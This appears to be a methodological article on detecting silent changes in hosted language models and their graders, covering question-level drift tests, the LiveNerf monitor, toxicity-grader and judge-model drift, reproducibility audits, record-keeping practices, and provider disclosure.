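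Cacioli asked four small open-weight models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times each at temperature 0.7. Accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. S_diff was 0.055, so a question counted as changed if the number of correct answers out of ten differed by two or more. By this standard, Qwen 3 did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. It improved in physics, economics and psychology but did worse in law.

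Accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1, again with many changes in both directions. The paper is inconsistent about how many questions changed, with some results implying 426 and others 591.

The index uses one S_diff for all questions, although chance affects some far more than others. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, so the index would flag about half of such questions even if the model had not changed. This weakness matters more for Llama, whose median shift was five answers out of ten, than for Qwen, whose median was nine. Most of Qwen's changes are too large for chance to explain.

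Cacioli's permutation test allows up to 299 improvements by chance for Qwen, which is the limit one would get by keeping all 560 changes and tossing a coin for the direction of each. A test of that kind can show that improvements outnumber losses, but not that the changes themselves are real.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the same pattern. Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions 50 times each and tested each question separately for a change between models. They counted a question as changed only if its share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions. When they shuffled the answers between models, the procedure found no changes.

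All nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three benchmarks) showed improvements on some questions and losses on others. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. It was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

Single answers are a poor guide to which questions a model's performance reliably changed on. Across the nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes. When they picked one answer at random from each model, the grades showed the change in only 207 of them. An evaluator with one answer per question can still test the difference in total scores, but shouldn't publish a list of the questions on which a model got worse.

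### LiveNerf's test of Claude Opus 5.5

LiveNerf is an open-source project that checks whether Claude Opus 5.5 has become worse since its release. NinjaHawk, the developer who runs it, began collecting data on 24 September, two and a half days after the model's launch (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, four times each. The model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. NinjaHawk kept 78 that it sometimes missed and has run them every day since, along with 12 control questions.

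By 27 October, LiveNerf had 34 consecutive days of results. It compares ten-day windows with the first ten days:

| Ten-day window | Output tokens (median) | Accuracy | Difference from the first window (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 588 | 58.4% | – |
| Second | 606 | 59.2% | +0.7 points (1.8) |
| Third | 594 | 57.1% | −1.5 points (1.8) |

Neither change is significant, but the test could have missed a moderate decline. LiveNerf reports a change only at 99% confidence, which requires a difference of at least 2.58 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true drop must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 3.42 in total. With a standard error of 1.8 points, that is a drop of about 6.2 points. The equivalent figure for NinjaHawk is 6.6 points.

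An equivalence test would support a firmer conclusion. The evaluator decides in advance how large a change would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a change of that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines this method with a comparison of two samples from the same model and a trial on changes known to be real. If LiveNerf had set a limit of 5 points beforehand, its last window would have passed at the usual 5% level, because the lower bound is −1.5 − 1.64 × 1.8, or −4.5 points.

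NinjaHawk also tested LiveNerf on known changes, with mixed results:

| Deliberate change | Accuracy ± standard error | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Effort lowered from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Effort lowered from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | About −23% |

None of the three drops in accuracy was significant. The daily windows contain more data than these trials, but with a standard error of 1.8 points, LiveNerf would easily detect a drop of 8.3 points and would probably still miss one of 4.2. Token counts are more informative. The median token count stayed within about 3% of its baseline in both later windows, which is good evidence that Anthropic did not quietly cut effort from high to medium for these requests.

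Choosing questions that the model sometimes misses makes the test more sensitive but less representative. A drop of 6.6 points on the panel is about five correct answers out of 78. If nothing else changed, the same loss would lower the score on all 2,336 questions by only 0.2 points. A fault could also affect the questions that Opus 5.5 answered correctly every time, and the panel provides little evidence about those.

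The selection also favoured questions that are hard to grade. Of 80 questions that NinjaHawk reviewed, eight appeared to have a wrong answer key and about 30 were ambiguous. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged, which was the right choice for a comparison over time, because the same wrong keys apply on every date and removing questions midway could itself have changed the score. But wrong keys penalise correct answers, so a panel with many of them is a weak measure of how good the model is.

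LiveNerf sends its questions through Claude Code instead of calling the API directly. NinjaHawk fixed the Claude Code version, the prompts and the settings, so changes in newer versions should not affect LiveNerf's scores, though they could still affect users who installed those versions. If the scores drop, NinjaHawk will need to repeat the test through the API to learn whether the model or Claude Code is responsible.

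### The Perspective API

The grader can also change, which moves the score even if the model's answers stay the same. The Perspective API is a free service that estimates how toxic a text is, meaning how rude or disrespectful readers would find it. Researchers have often used it to grade language models, but its developers retrain it without announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored text that earlier researchers had already scored with the API. Because the text was identical, any difference in score must have come from the grader.

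One set of texts, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The API rated 21,744 of them as toxic when the set was published in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

The more lenient grader distorted comparisons between models. HELM's maintainers keep adding models to the benchmark, and they graded each model's text only once, when they added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues regraded the saved text of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic replies fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

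Researchers who copy old scores from another paper can make the same mistake. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared it with competing methods using their scores from an earlier study. A few months after publication, regrading lowered UDDIA's main toxicity score from 33.2% to 23.6%. The competitors' scores also fell, and UDDIA looked worse against them than before. Subtracting a fixed amount from all the old scores would not have corrected the comparison, because the update affected some methods' text more than others'.

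### Hosted models as judges

A hosted model that judges other models' answers can drift in the same way. The choice of judge can matter more than the number of questions, because adding questions does not reduce the differences between judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judges to grade 141 replies from a safety benchmark. General differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. A judge's general leniency cancels out of a comparison between June and November if the same unchanged judge grades both sets of answers, but if the judge changes in between, the difference in leniency becomes part of the result.

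Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested what happens when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as judge. They had three pairs of open-weight models grade the same machine-learning research proposals, and distinguished three kinds of change:

| What changes | How it shows | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | All scores shift, but their order stays the same | Convert old scores to the new scale |
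| Order | Some answers overtake others | Regrade all the answers |
| Resolution | Most answers get the same score | Reject the new judge |

Newer judges were not reliably stricter than older ones. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. Switching from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 would have replaced 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%.

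Converting scores between scales is less useful than it appears from the table. A conversion formula can correct an average but cannot restore the old ranking. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change mainly as one of leniency, yet it replaced 37% of the top selection. They propose a trial of about 200 gradings to identify the kind of change before a new judge grades anything important. If the answers were saved, regrading all of them is safer.

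A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared MiniMax's hosted models from M2 to M2.7 and found no robust gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

A judge's instructions can affect its verdicts even when the model version is fixed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had one version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' saved answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Telling the judge to prioritise accuracy hardly moved the overall score, but the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than when the judging was repeated with the same instructions. An evaluator who checks a new judging prompt only by its average score could miss these changes.

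To monitor a judge, an evaluator can set aside some answers that people have graded and have the judge regrade them regularly. The model under test cannot affect these saved answers, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the switch in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the system under test. Because the switch was between two different models, the result is weaker evidence that the method would detect a small update to one model.

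Repeatedly checking a judge for changes increases the risk of a false alarm, just as repeatedly probing an endpoint does. When Li ran an ordinary test at the 5% threshold after every new grade, it raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Li's method limits the total risk of a false alarm no matter how often the evaluator checks.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked twelve hosted judge models for silent drift by having them score the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of data collection, and found none. Such checks add little to the cost of a study, but 12 essays can reveal only a fairly large shift.

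### Linking results from two dates

Suppose model A scored 70% in June and model B scores 72% in November, after changes to the harness and the judge. The best way to compare them is to run A again in November, alternating its requests with B's so that both run under the same conditions. If A now scores 66%, B's lead under the new conditions is 6 points instead of 2.

The rerun makes the comparison fair but doesn't explain why A lost 4 points. To measure the judge's effect, the evaluator can regrade A's June answers with the November judge. If they now score 67%, the judge accounts for 3 of the 4 points. The remaining point could come from the harness, the provider or chance. A control model, an open-weight model that the evaluator stores and runs locally, can help separate the harness's effect from the provider's.

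| Test in November | What is the same as in June | What a changed score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the saved June answers | The answers | The grader |
| Rerun the control model, using the June grader | Weights, serving software and grader | The harness |
| Rerun the hosted snapshot, using the June harness and grader | Everything the evaluator controls | The provider |

The control model should score near the middle of the benchmark's range. If it already fails nearly every question, its score can barely drop when a new harness makes the test harder. The control model should also answer in a similar style to the hosted models. For example, if the new harness expects a different answer format, a model that already uses that format will lose nothing while others lose several points.

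Evaluators shouldn't subtract the control model's change from the other models' changes, because subtraction adds noise. If the hosted model fell by 4 points and the control by 2, each with a standard error of 1.5, the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is too small to distinguish from noise. When the control model's score changes, it is better to find the fault in the harness and repeat the run.

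Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for benchmarks that grow over time. The maintainers keep a control set of texts and regrade it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they regrade every earlier model.

Researchers can also use saved answers to check whether a conclusion depends on the grading rule. IFBench has a strict rule and a loose one that tolerates differences in formatting. In Xu and Wu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under the strict rule, but only 0.04 points lower when the same answers were graded under the loose rule. Xu and Wu could therefore establish, without sending another request, that Sol had become worse at matching the exact format but not at the rest of the task.

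### After a model's retirement

After a provider retires model A, the evaluator can still regrade A's saved answers and compare them question by question with B's, because the paired test uses A's grades and doesn't require rerunning A. If the evaluator kept the June harness and B accepts the same settings, the evaluator can run B in that harness. This removes most of the differences that a rerun of A would have removed.

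The evaluator can't reduce the noise in A's answers now that A has been retired. With 500 questions, one saved answer from A to each, and the values used in Miller's example, the smallest detectable difference between A and B is about 6.6 points, even if B answers every question thousands of times. If the evaluator had collected 50 answers to each question from A before the provider retired it, collecting 50 from B would reduce this difference to 4.3 points. The evaluator also can't find out now whether a temporary fault on the provider's servers lowered A's score in June.

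If the harness or grader no longer exists, an evaluator can still compare A and B through a third model, C. Suppose the evaluator ran A and C side by side in June, and C and B side by side in November. Adding C's lead over A in June to B's lead over C in November gives an estimate of B's lead over A. Each comparison adds noise, so two comparisons with standard errors of 1.5 points each give a combined standard error of 2.1, and four give 3.0. The estimate also assumes that C stayed the same and that the changes in the test did not favour one model over another. A locally stored model does stay the same, so it is a good idea to include one in every round of testing.

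If the evaluator has only A's total score, they must use the unpaired comparison and cannot correct for a changed grader. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to mark such scores as outdated or remove them.

Providers also retire judge models. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-4.1 snapshots in January 2027. Until then, evaluators who use one as a judge can have it and its replacement grade the same saved answers to measure how much the two differ.

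## What evaluators should fix, record and publish

Published results often fail to reproduce simply because the researchers left out code, settings or even the model's name, rather than because the model changed. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team got five of those to run. It partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

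The team repeated most experiments 30 times and counted an original value as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the new values. The table gives one result from each study.

| Study | Result | Published | Range of reruns | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Python programs translated correctly | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Quality score for summaries of PHP code | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 | Not reproduced |
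| Siddiq and colleagues | Text-search patterns equivalent to the reference | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% | Not reproduced |
| Zhou and colleagues | Precision in finding security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Xiao and colleagues | Accuracy in grouping OpenStack log entries | 0.968 | 0.971–0.990 | Partly reproduced |

Noisy measures pass this rule more easily. The precision in the fourth row varied so much that almost any plausible published value would have passed, while the log-grouping score missed by only 0.003. The 25-point gap in the first row is a real failure, but its cause is unknown. Pan and colleagues had not named a GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir's team had to choose one. The team also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs.

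The failure to reproduce the study by Ahmed and colleagues affected its conclusion as well as its numbers. Their method of adding information to prompts beat a simpler one in the original study but did worse than it on Python and PHP in the reruns.

Missing or faulty materials were a bigger obstacle than money. Thirty repetitions cost $30 to $40 for four of the studies, and 15 repetitions of the fifth cost about $450. Among the 18 promising papers, Angermeir and colleagues found missing files in six, conflicting or unspecified library versions in six, faulty code in five, retired models in five and incomplete instructions in four. Only model retirement is specific to commercial models. Across all 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data, eight did not name the model, and only 29 gave the temperature. The team did not ask the original researchers for help, so some of the other studies might still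 run with their assistance.

### Before the run

The evaluator first chooses a snapshot, so that others can test the same version later, and looks up its retirement date. If the question is about an alias, the evaluator runs a snapshot alongside it.

Evaluators should write every setting into the request, including those that match the default. Otherwise, a comparison of two models may also reflect differences in their default effort levels. A few trial requests can reveal settings that the API rejects, though an intermediary may drop a setting without returning an error. Turning off memory, stored conversations and automatic fallback models makes each answer depend only on its own question and the chosen model. A later evaluator can then rerun 50 of the 500 questions and compare the new answers with the originals.

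Evaluators should give the harness a version number, list the exact version of every library, and preferably save a container image. A colleague should run the harness on another computer before publication, which would catch many of the missing files and machine-specific file paths that stopped Angermeir's team. If the evaluator uses an identical harness in June and November, a change in score can't come from the harness.

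The evaluator should also decide in advance how to score refusals, cut-off replies and server errors. Claude Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond, 93% and 56%, came from different ways of handling refusals. Two runs are comparable only if they follow the same scoring rule or their saved replies can be rescored under a common one.

### During the run

If model A answers in the morning and model B in the afternoon, a network fault at 3 p.m. affects only B. A harness that alternates between the models spreads such faults over both, which makes the comparison fairer. Alternating can't correct for a fault that affects only one provider's servers.

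A three-week run may include answers from before and after an unannounced repair, so its average may describe neither version. A four-hour run has a clear date, but it could fall entirely within a temporary fault, as could have happened to a test of Claude Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025. Two complete short runs a week apart reduce both risks, and the difference between their scores gives later evaluators a first indication of how much the score varies from day to day.

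Collecting several answers per question in each run lets the evaluator compare individual questions as well as totals. The harness should also include a few control questions that the model has always answered correctly, such as "What is 17 × 24?" If the model starts getting these wrong, the evaluator can pause and look for a fault before paying for the remaining requests. The evaluator also runs the local control model through the same harness.

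### After the run

The evaluator should keep every request exactly as the harness sent it, along with the full response. Saved replies can be regraded later, and saving the grade for each question allows paired comparisons. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of trust benchmarks across successive open-weight models, stored only counts, so nobody can reanalyse its results question by question. Its software now saves individual results. Saving 5,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each takes only about 40 megabytes.

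Response metadata includes the returned model name, response ID, time, token counts, reason for stopping and any system fingerprint. A later evaluator can use the times to check a run against a provider's incident reports, and the token counts to check for a drop in reasoning.

Evaluators should also record errors and retries. If long answers often time out and the harness retries until a reply arrives, the saved answers will include too many short ones. A later run with a longer time limit could then score differently even though the model is the same.

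Evaluators should record the grader's code version or, if the grader is a model, its snapshot, settings and prompt. An evaluator who repeats a June evaluation in November can then grade both sets of answers with the June judge, if it is still available.

Questions and answers published online may end up in the training data of later models, which would raise their scores. For a private benchmark, the evaluator can publish the grades under numbered question IDs and give other researchers the full text on request.

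### An example record

This record describes an invented run of a 500-question benchmark:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:00–13:10 UTC; second run planned for 19 November |
| Interface | Anthropic's Messages API, called directly |
| Model requested | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Model returned | claude-opus-5-5 in every reply |
| Settings | Effort medium; maximum 16,000 output tokens; temperature not sent |
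| System prompt and tools | "Answer with a number or a single letter."; no tools |
| State | New message list for each request; no threads, caching or fallback models |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2, with file checksum |
| Harness | Version 3.4.1, with container image and library list |
| Order and repeats | Ten answers per question; order shuffled with seed 1112; alternated with a second model |
| Controls | 20 easy questions, all correct; one local open-weight model, with checksum of its weights |
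| Outcomes | 5,000 requests: 4,958 complete answers, 22 refusals, 12 cut-off replies, 8 server errors after three retries each |
| Grader | Exact-match program, version 2.0 |
| Scoring rule | Refusals and cut-off replies count as wrong; server errors excluded |
| Score | 3,494 correct out of 4,992, or 70.0%; standard error 1.5 points, from the 500 question averages |
| Saved files | All requests, responses, error messages, times and grades |

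An evaluator who excluded the refusals and cut-off replies would get 70.5% from the same answers. The record lets readers calculate both figures, so they won't mistake the half-point difference for a change in the model.

### The drift-audit proposal

A complete record describes what happened on one date. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, proposes that authors also supply a way to check the model later. It would require a "drift-audit artifact" from any paper whose main claims rely on a hosted model. The artifact has three parts:

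- a small set of probes that test whether particular behaviours still hold
- a machine-readable record of where the results came from
- a script that reruns the probes and describes any change

The probes test invariants, which are properties that should stay the same even when a reply's wording changes. One probe might check that a reply has the required data fields, another that the model calls a calculator when told to use one, and a third that it still refuses a particular request. If a rerun of the paper's experiment gives a different result and the calculator probe now fails, the researcher can start by checking the model's calculator calls.

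Invariants are less useful for detecting small differences in accuracy. A model could pass every format and refusal probe while its mathematics score falls by 3 points. A paper that claims a 2-point lead should therefore include some of its own benchmark questions in the probes, with the original answers and grades.

The artifact also needs baseline pass rates from the time of publication. Suppose a paper has 50 probes and an unchanged model passes each one 99% of the time. The chance that at least one fails in a single rerun is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If evaluators run each probe several times before publication, later readers can compare pass rates instead of treating one failure as evidence of drift.

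A "bounded cost" is an aim of the position paper, and the API bill should be small for most papers. Fifty probes with ten repetitions each require 500 requests. If each request uses 300 input tokens and 200 output tokens, one audit costs $3.25 at illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. With a reasoning model that writes 3,000 tokens per request, the audit would cost about $38. The one-token tests developed by Chauvin and colleagues could run between audits for a few dollars a year or less.

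The larger burden is labour, because someone has to choose good probes and keep the script working as APIs change. A conference rule won't guarantee that someone does this work. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers with a badge certifying their materials as reusable no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Once the provider retires a model, the script is useless for that model, but the saved record remains useful.

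Researchers who use a model throughout a long study can apply the same idea before they publish. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and also on a schedule, perhaps every three months. The scheduled checks can catch changes that the researchers don't know about.

### Two reporting standards

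Two recent standards cover much of the record above. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what researchers must report from what they should report. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) introduces *GUIDE-LLM*, a 14-item checklist. Each item needed more than two-thirds of the votes from a panel of 80 experts.

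| Information | Baltes and colleagues | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Must give the exact model or tool version | Provider, size and exact version or ID |
| Date | Must give the date of the experiments | Date of access |
| Interface | Should describe hosting and access | API, web or local; ongoing chat or separate calls |
| Settings | Must give configured values; should give defaults too | Relevant settings, including reasoning effort and number of runs |
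| Fingerprint | Should report it | No item |
| Prompts | Must publish them, with exceptions for confidentiality | Exact prompts and system instructions |
| Replies | Should publish full logs | Optional transcripts |

GUIDE-LLM has a separate item for persistent memory, so it is better at revealing carried-over context. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing full logs, which makes their guidelines better for comparisons over time. The GUIDE-LLM panel did not reach a consensus on transcripts, and the checklist lets authors answer "No" when asked whether they have shared their code. Authors can therefore complete the checklist without publishing what later researchers would need to regrade the model's answers.

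Both standards ask for a date, but a date can be too coarse. If a paper dated its tests only to 25 September 2026, the day of OpenAI's image fix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, readers could not tell whether the tests ran before or after the fix. Recording the time of every request would at least narrow this down.

### Closed models as baselines

Some researchers would go beyond keeping better records and stop using closed models as scientific baselines. A baseline is what a new method has to beat, and later researchers need to run it on new questions and under new conditions. They can't do that once the developer has withdrawn the model. Most of the study by Ahmed and colleagues used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, so Angermeir's team could not repeat that part. Outsiders also can't inspect a closed model's training data to check whether it contained the test questions.

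If researchers excluded closed models, they would know least about the systems people use most. Most of the papers that Angermeir's team examined used OpenAI's models. A study of how those models handle medical or security questions is useful even if it describes only one year's version. Excluding closed models can also make a new method look better than it is, if its strongest competitor is one of them.

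The objection is convincing against relying on a closed model alone, but it doesn't justify excluding closed models. Baltes and colleagues similarly recommend an open model as a baseline. They advise reviewers that testing an opaque system is a valid contribution, but a weaker one the less of the system others can inspect. They hold scientific instruments to a stricter standard of full disclosure, which a closed model used as a judge does not meet. Evaluators therefore have more reason to choose an open-weight judge than to avoid testing closed models.

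An open baseline cannot replace the closed model in every claim. If a prompting method adds 5 points to GPT-4's score and 1 point to Llama's, rerunning Llama ten years later will confirm only the 1-point gain. The rerun will still give later researchers a fixed result to compare with new models, provided the original team saved the weights and did not just rent access to the model from a host.

### What only providers can supply

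Evaluators can follow every step above and still not know what a provider changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked what nine model developers disclose:

| Disclosure | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Release notes or a change log | 8 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 |
| A change log that software can read | 2 |
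| The exact snapshot used in a published safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the API serves the evaluated version | 0 |

One person assigned the scores, and a second checked the evidence. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 developers and hosts and likewise found none whose public documents fully connect a safety evaluation to the system customers use.

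The most useful improvement would be for providers to log more than new model releases. Abraham and Bucknall propose that they log changes to system prompts, safety classifiers, routing and reasoning budgets within a fixed time. If these logs were machine-readable, a harness could mark every result that came before a relevant change. Hosts could also disclose numerical precision, as Together AI does for some models. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so callers can request exactly the same version later, though they still have to trust Replicate to run it.

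Logprobs would make undisclosed changes easier to detect, but developers have a reason not to release them for their best models, because competitors could use them to help copy a model. Chauvin therefore asks for logprobs especially on open-weight and older or smaller models, where this risk is low or absent.

Longer retention would help even more. A 60-day notice period is shorter than many journals' review times. Some models last longer on other platforms. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. For models with too few customers, a developer that has kept the weights could load them for a few days each year and run requests that researchers had submitted in advance. This would cost far less than keeping the model online and would let researchers collect the repeated answers that older studies lack.

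Providers would also have to permit the tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so, mostly by banning use of the service to build competing products. Cohere, which has one of the highest disclosure scores, explicitly prohibits access for benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.
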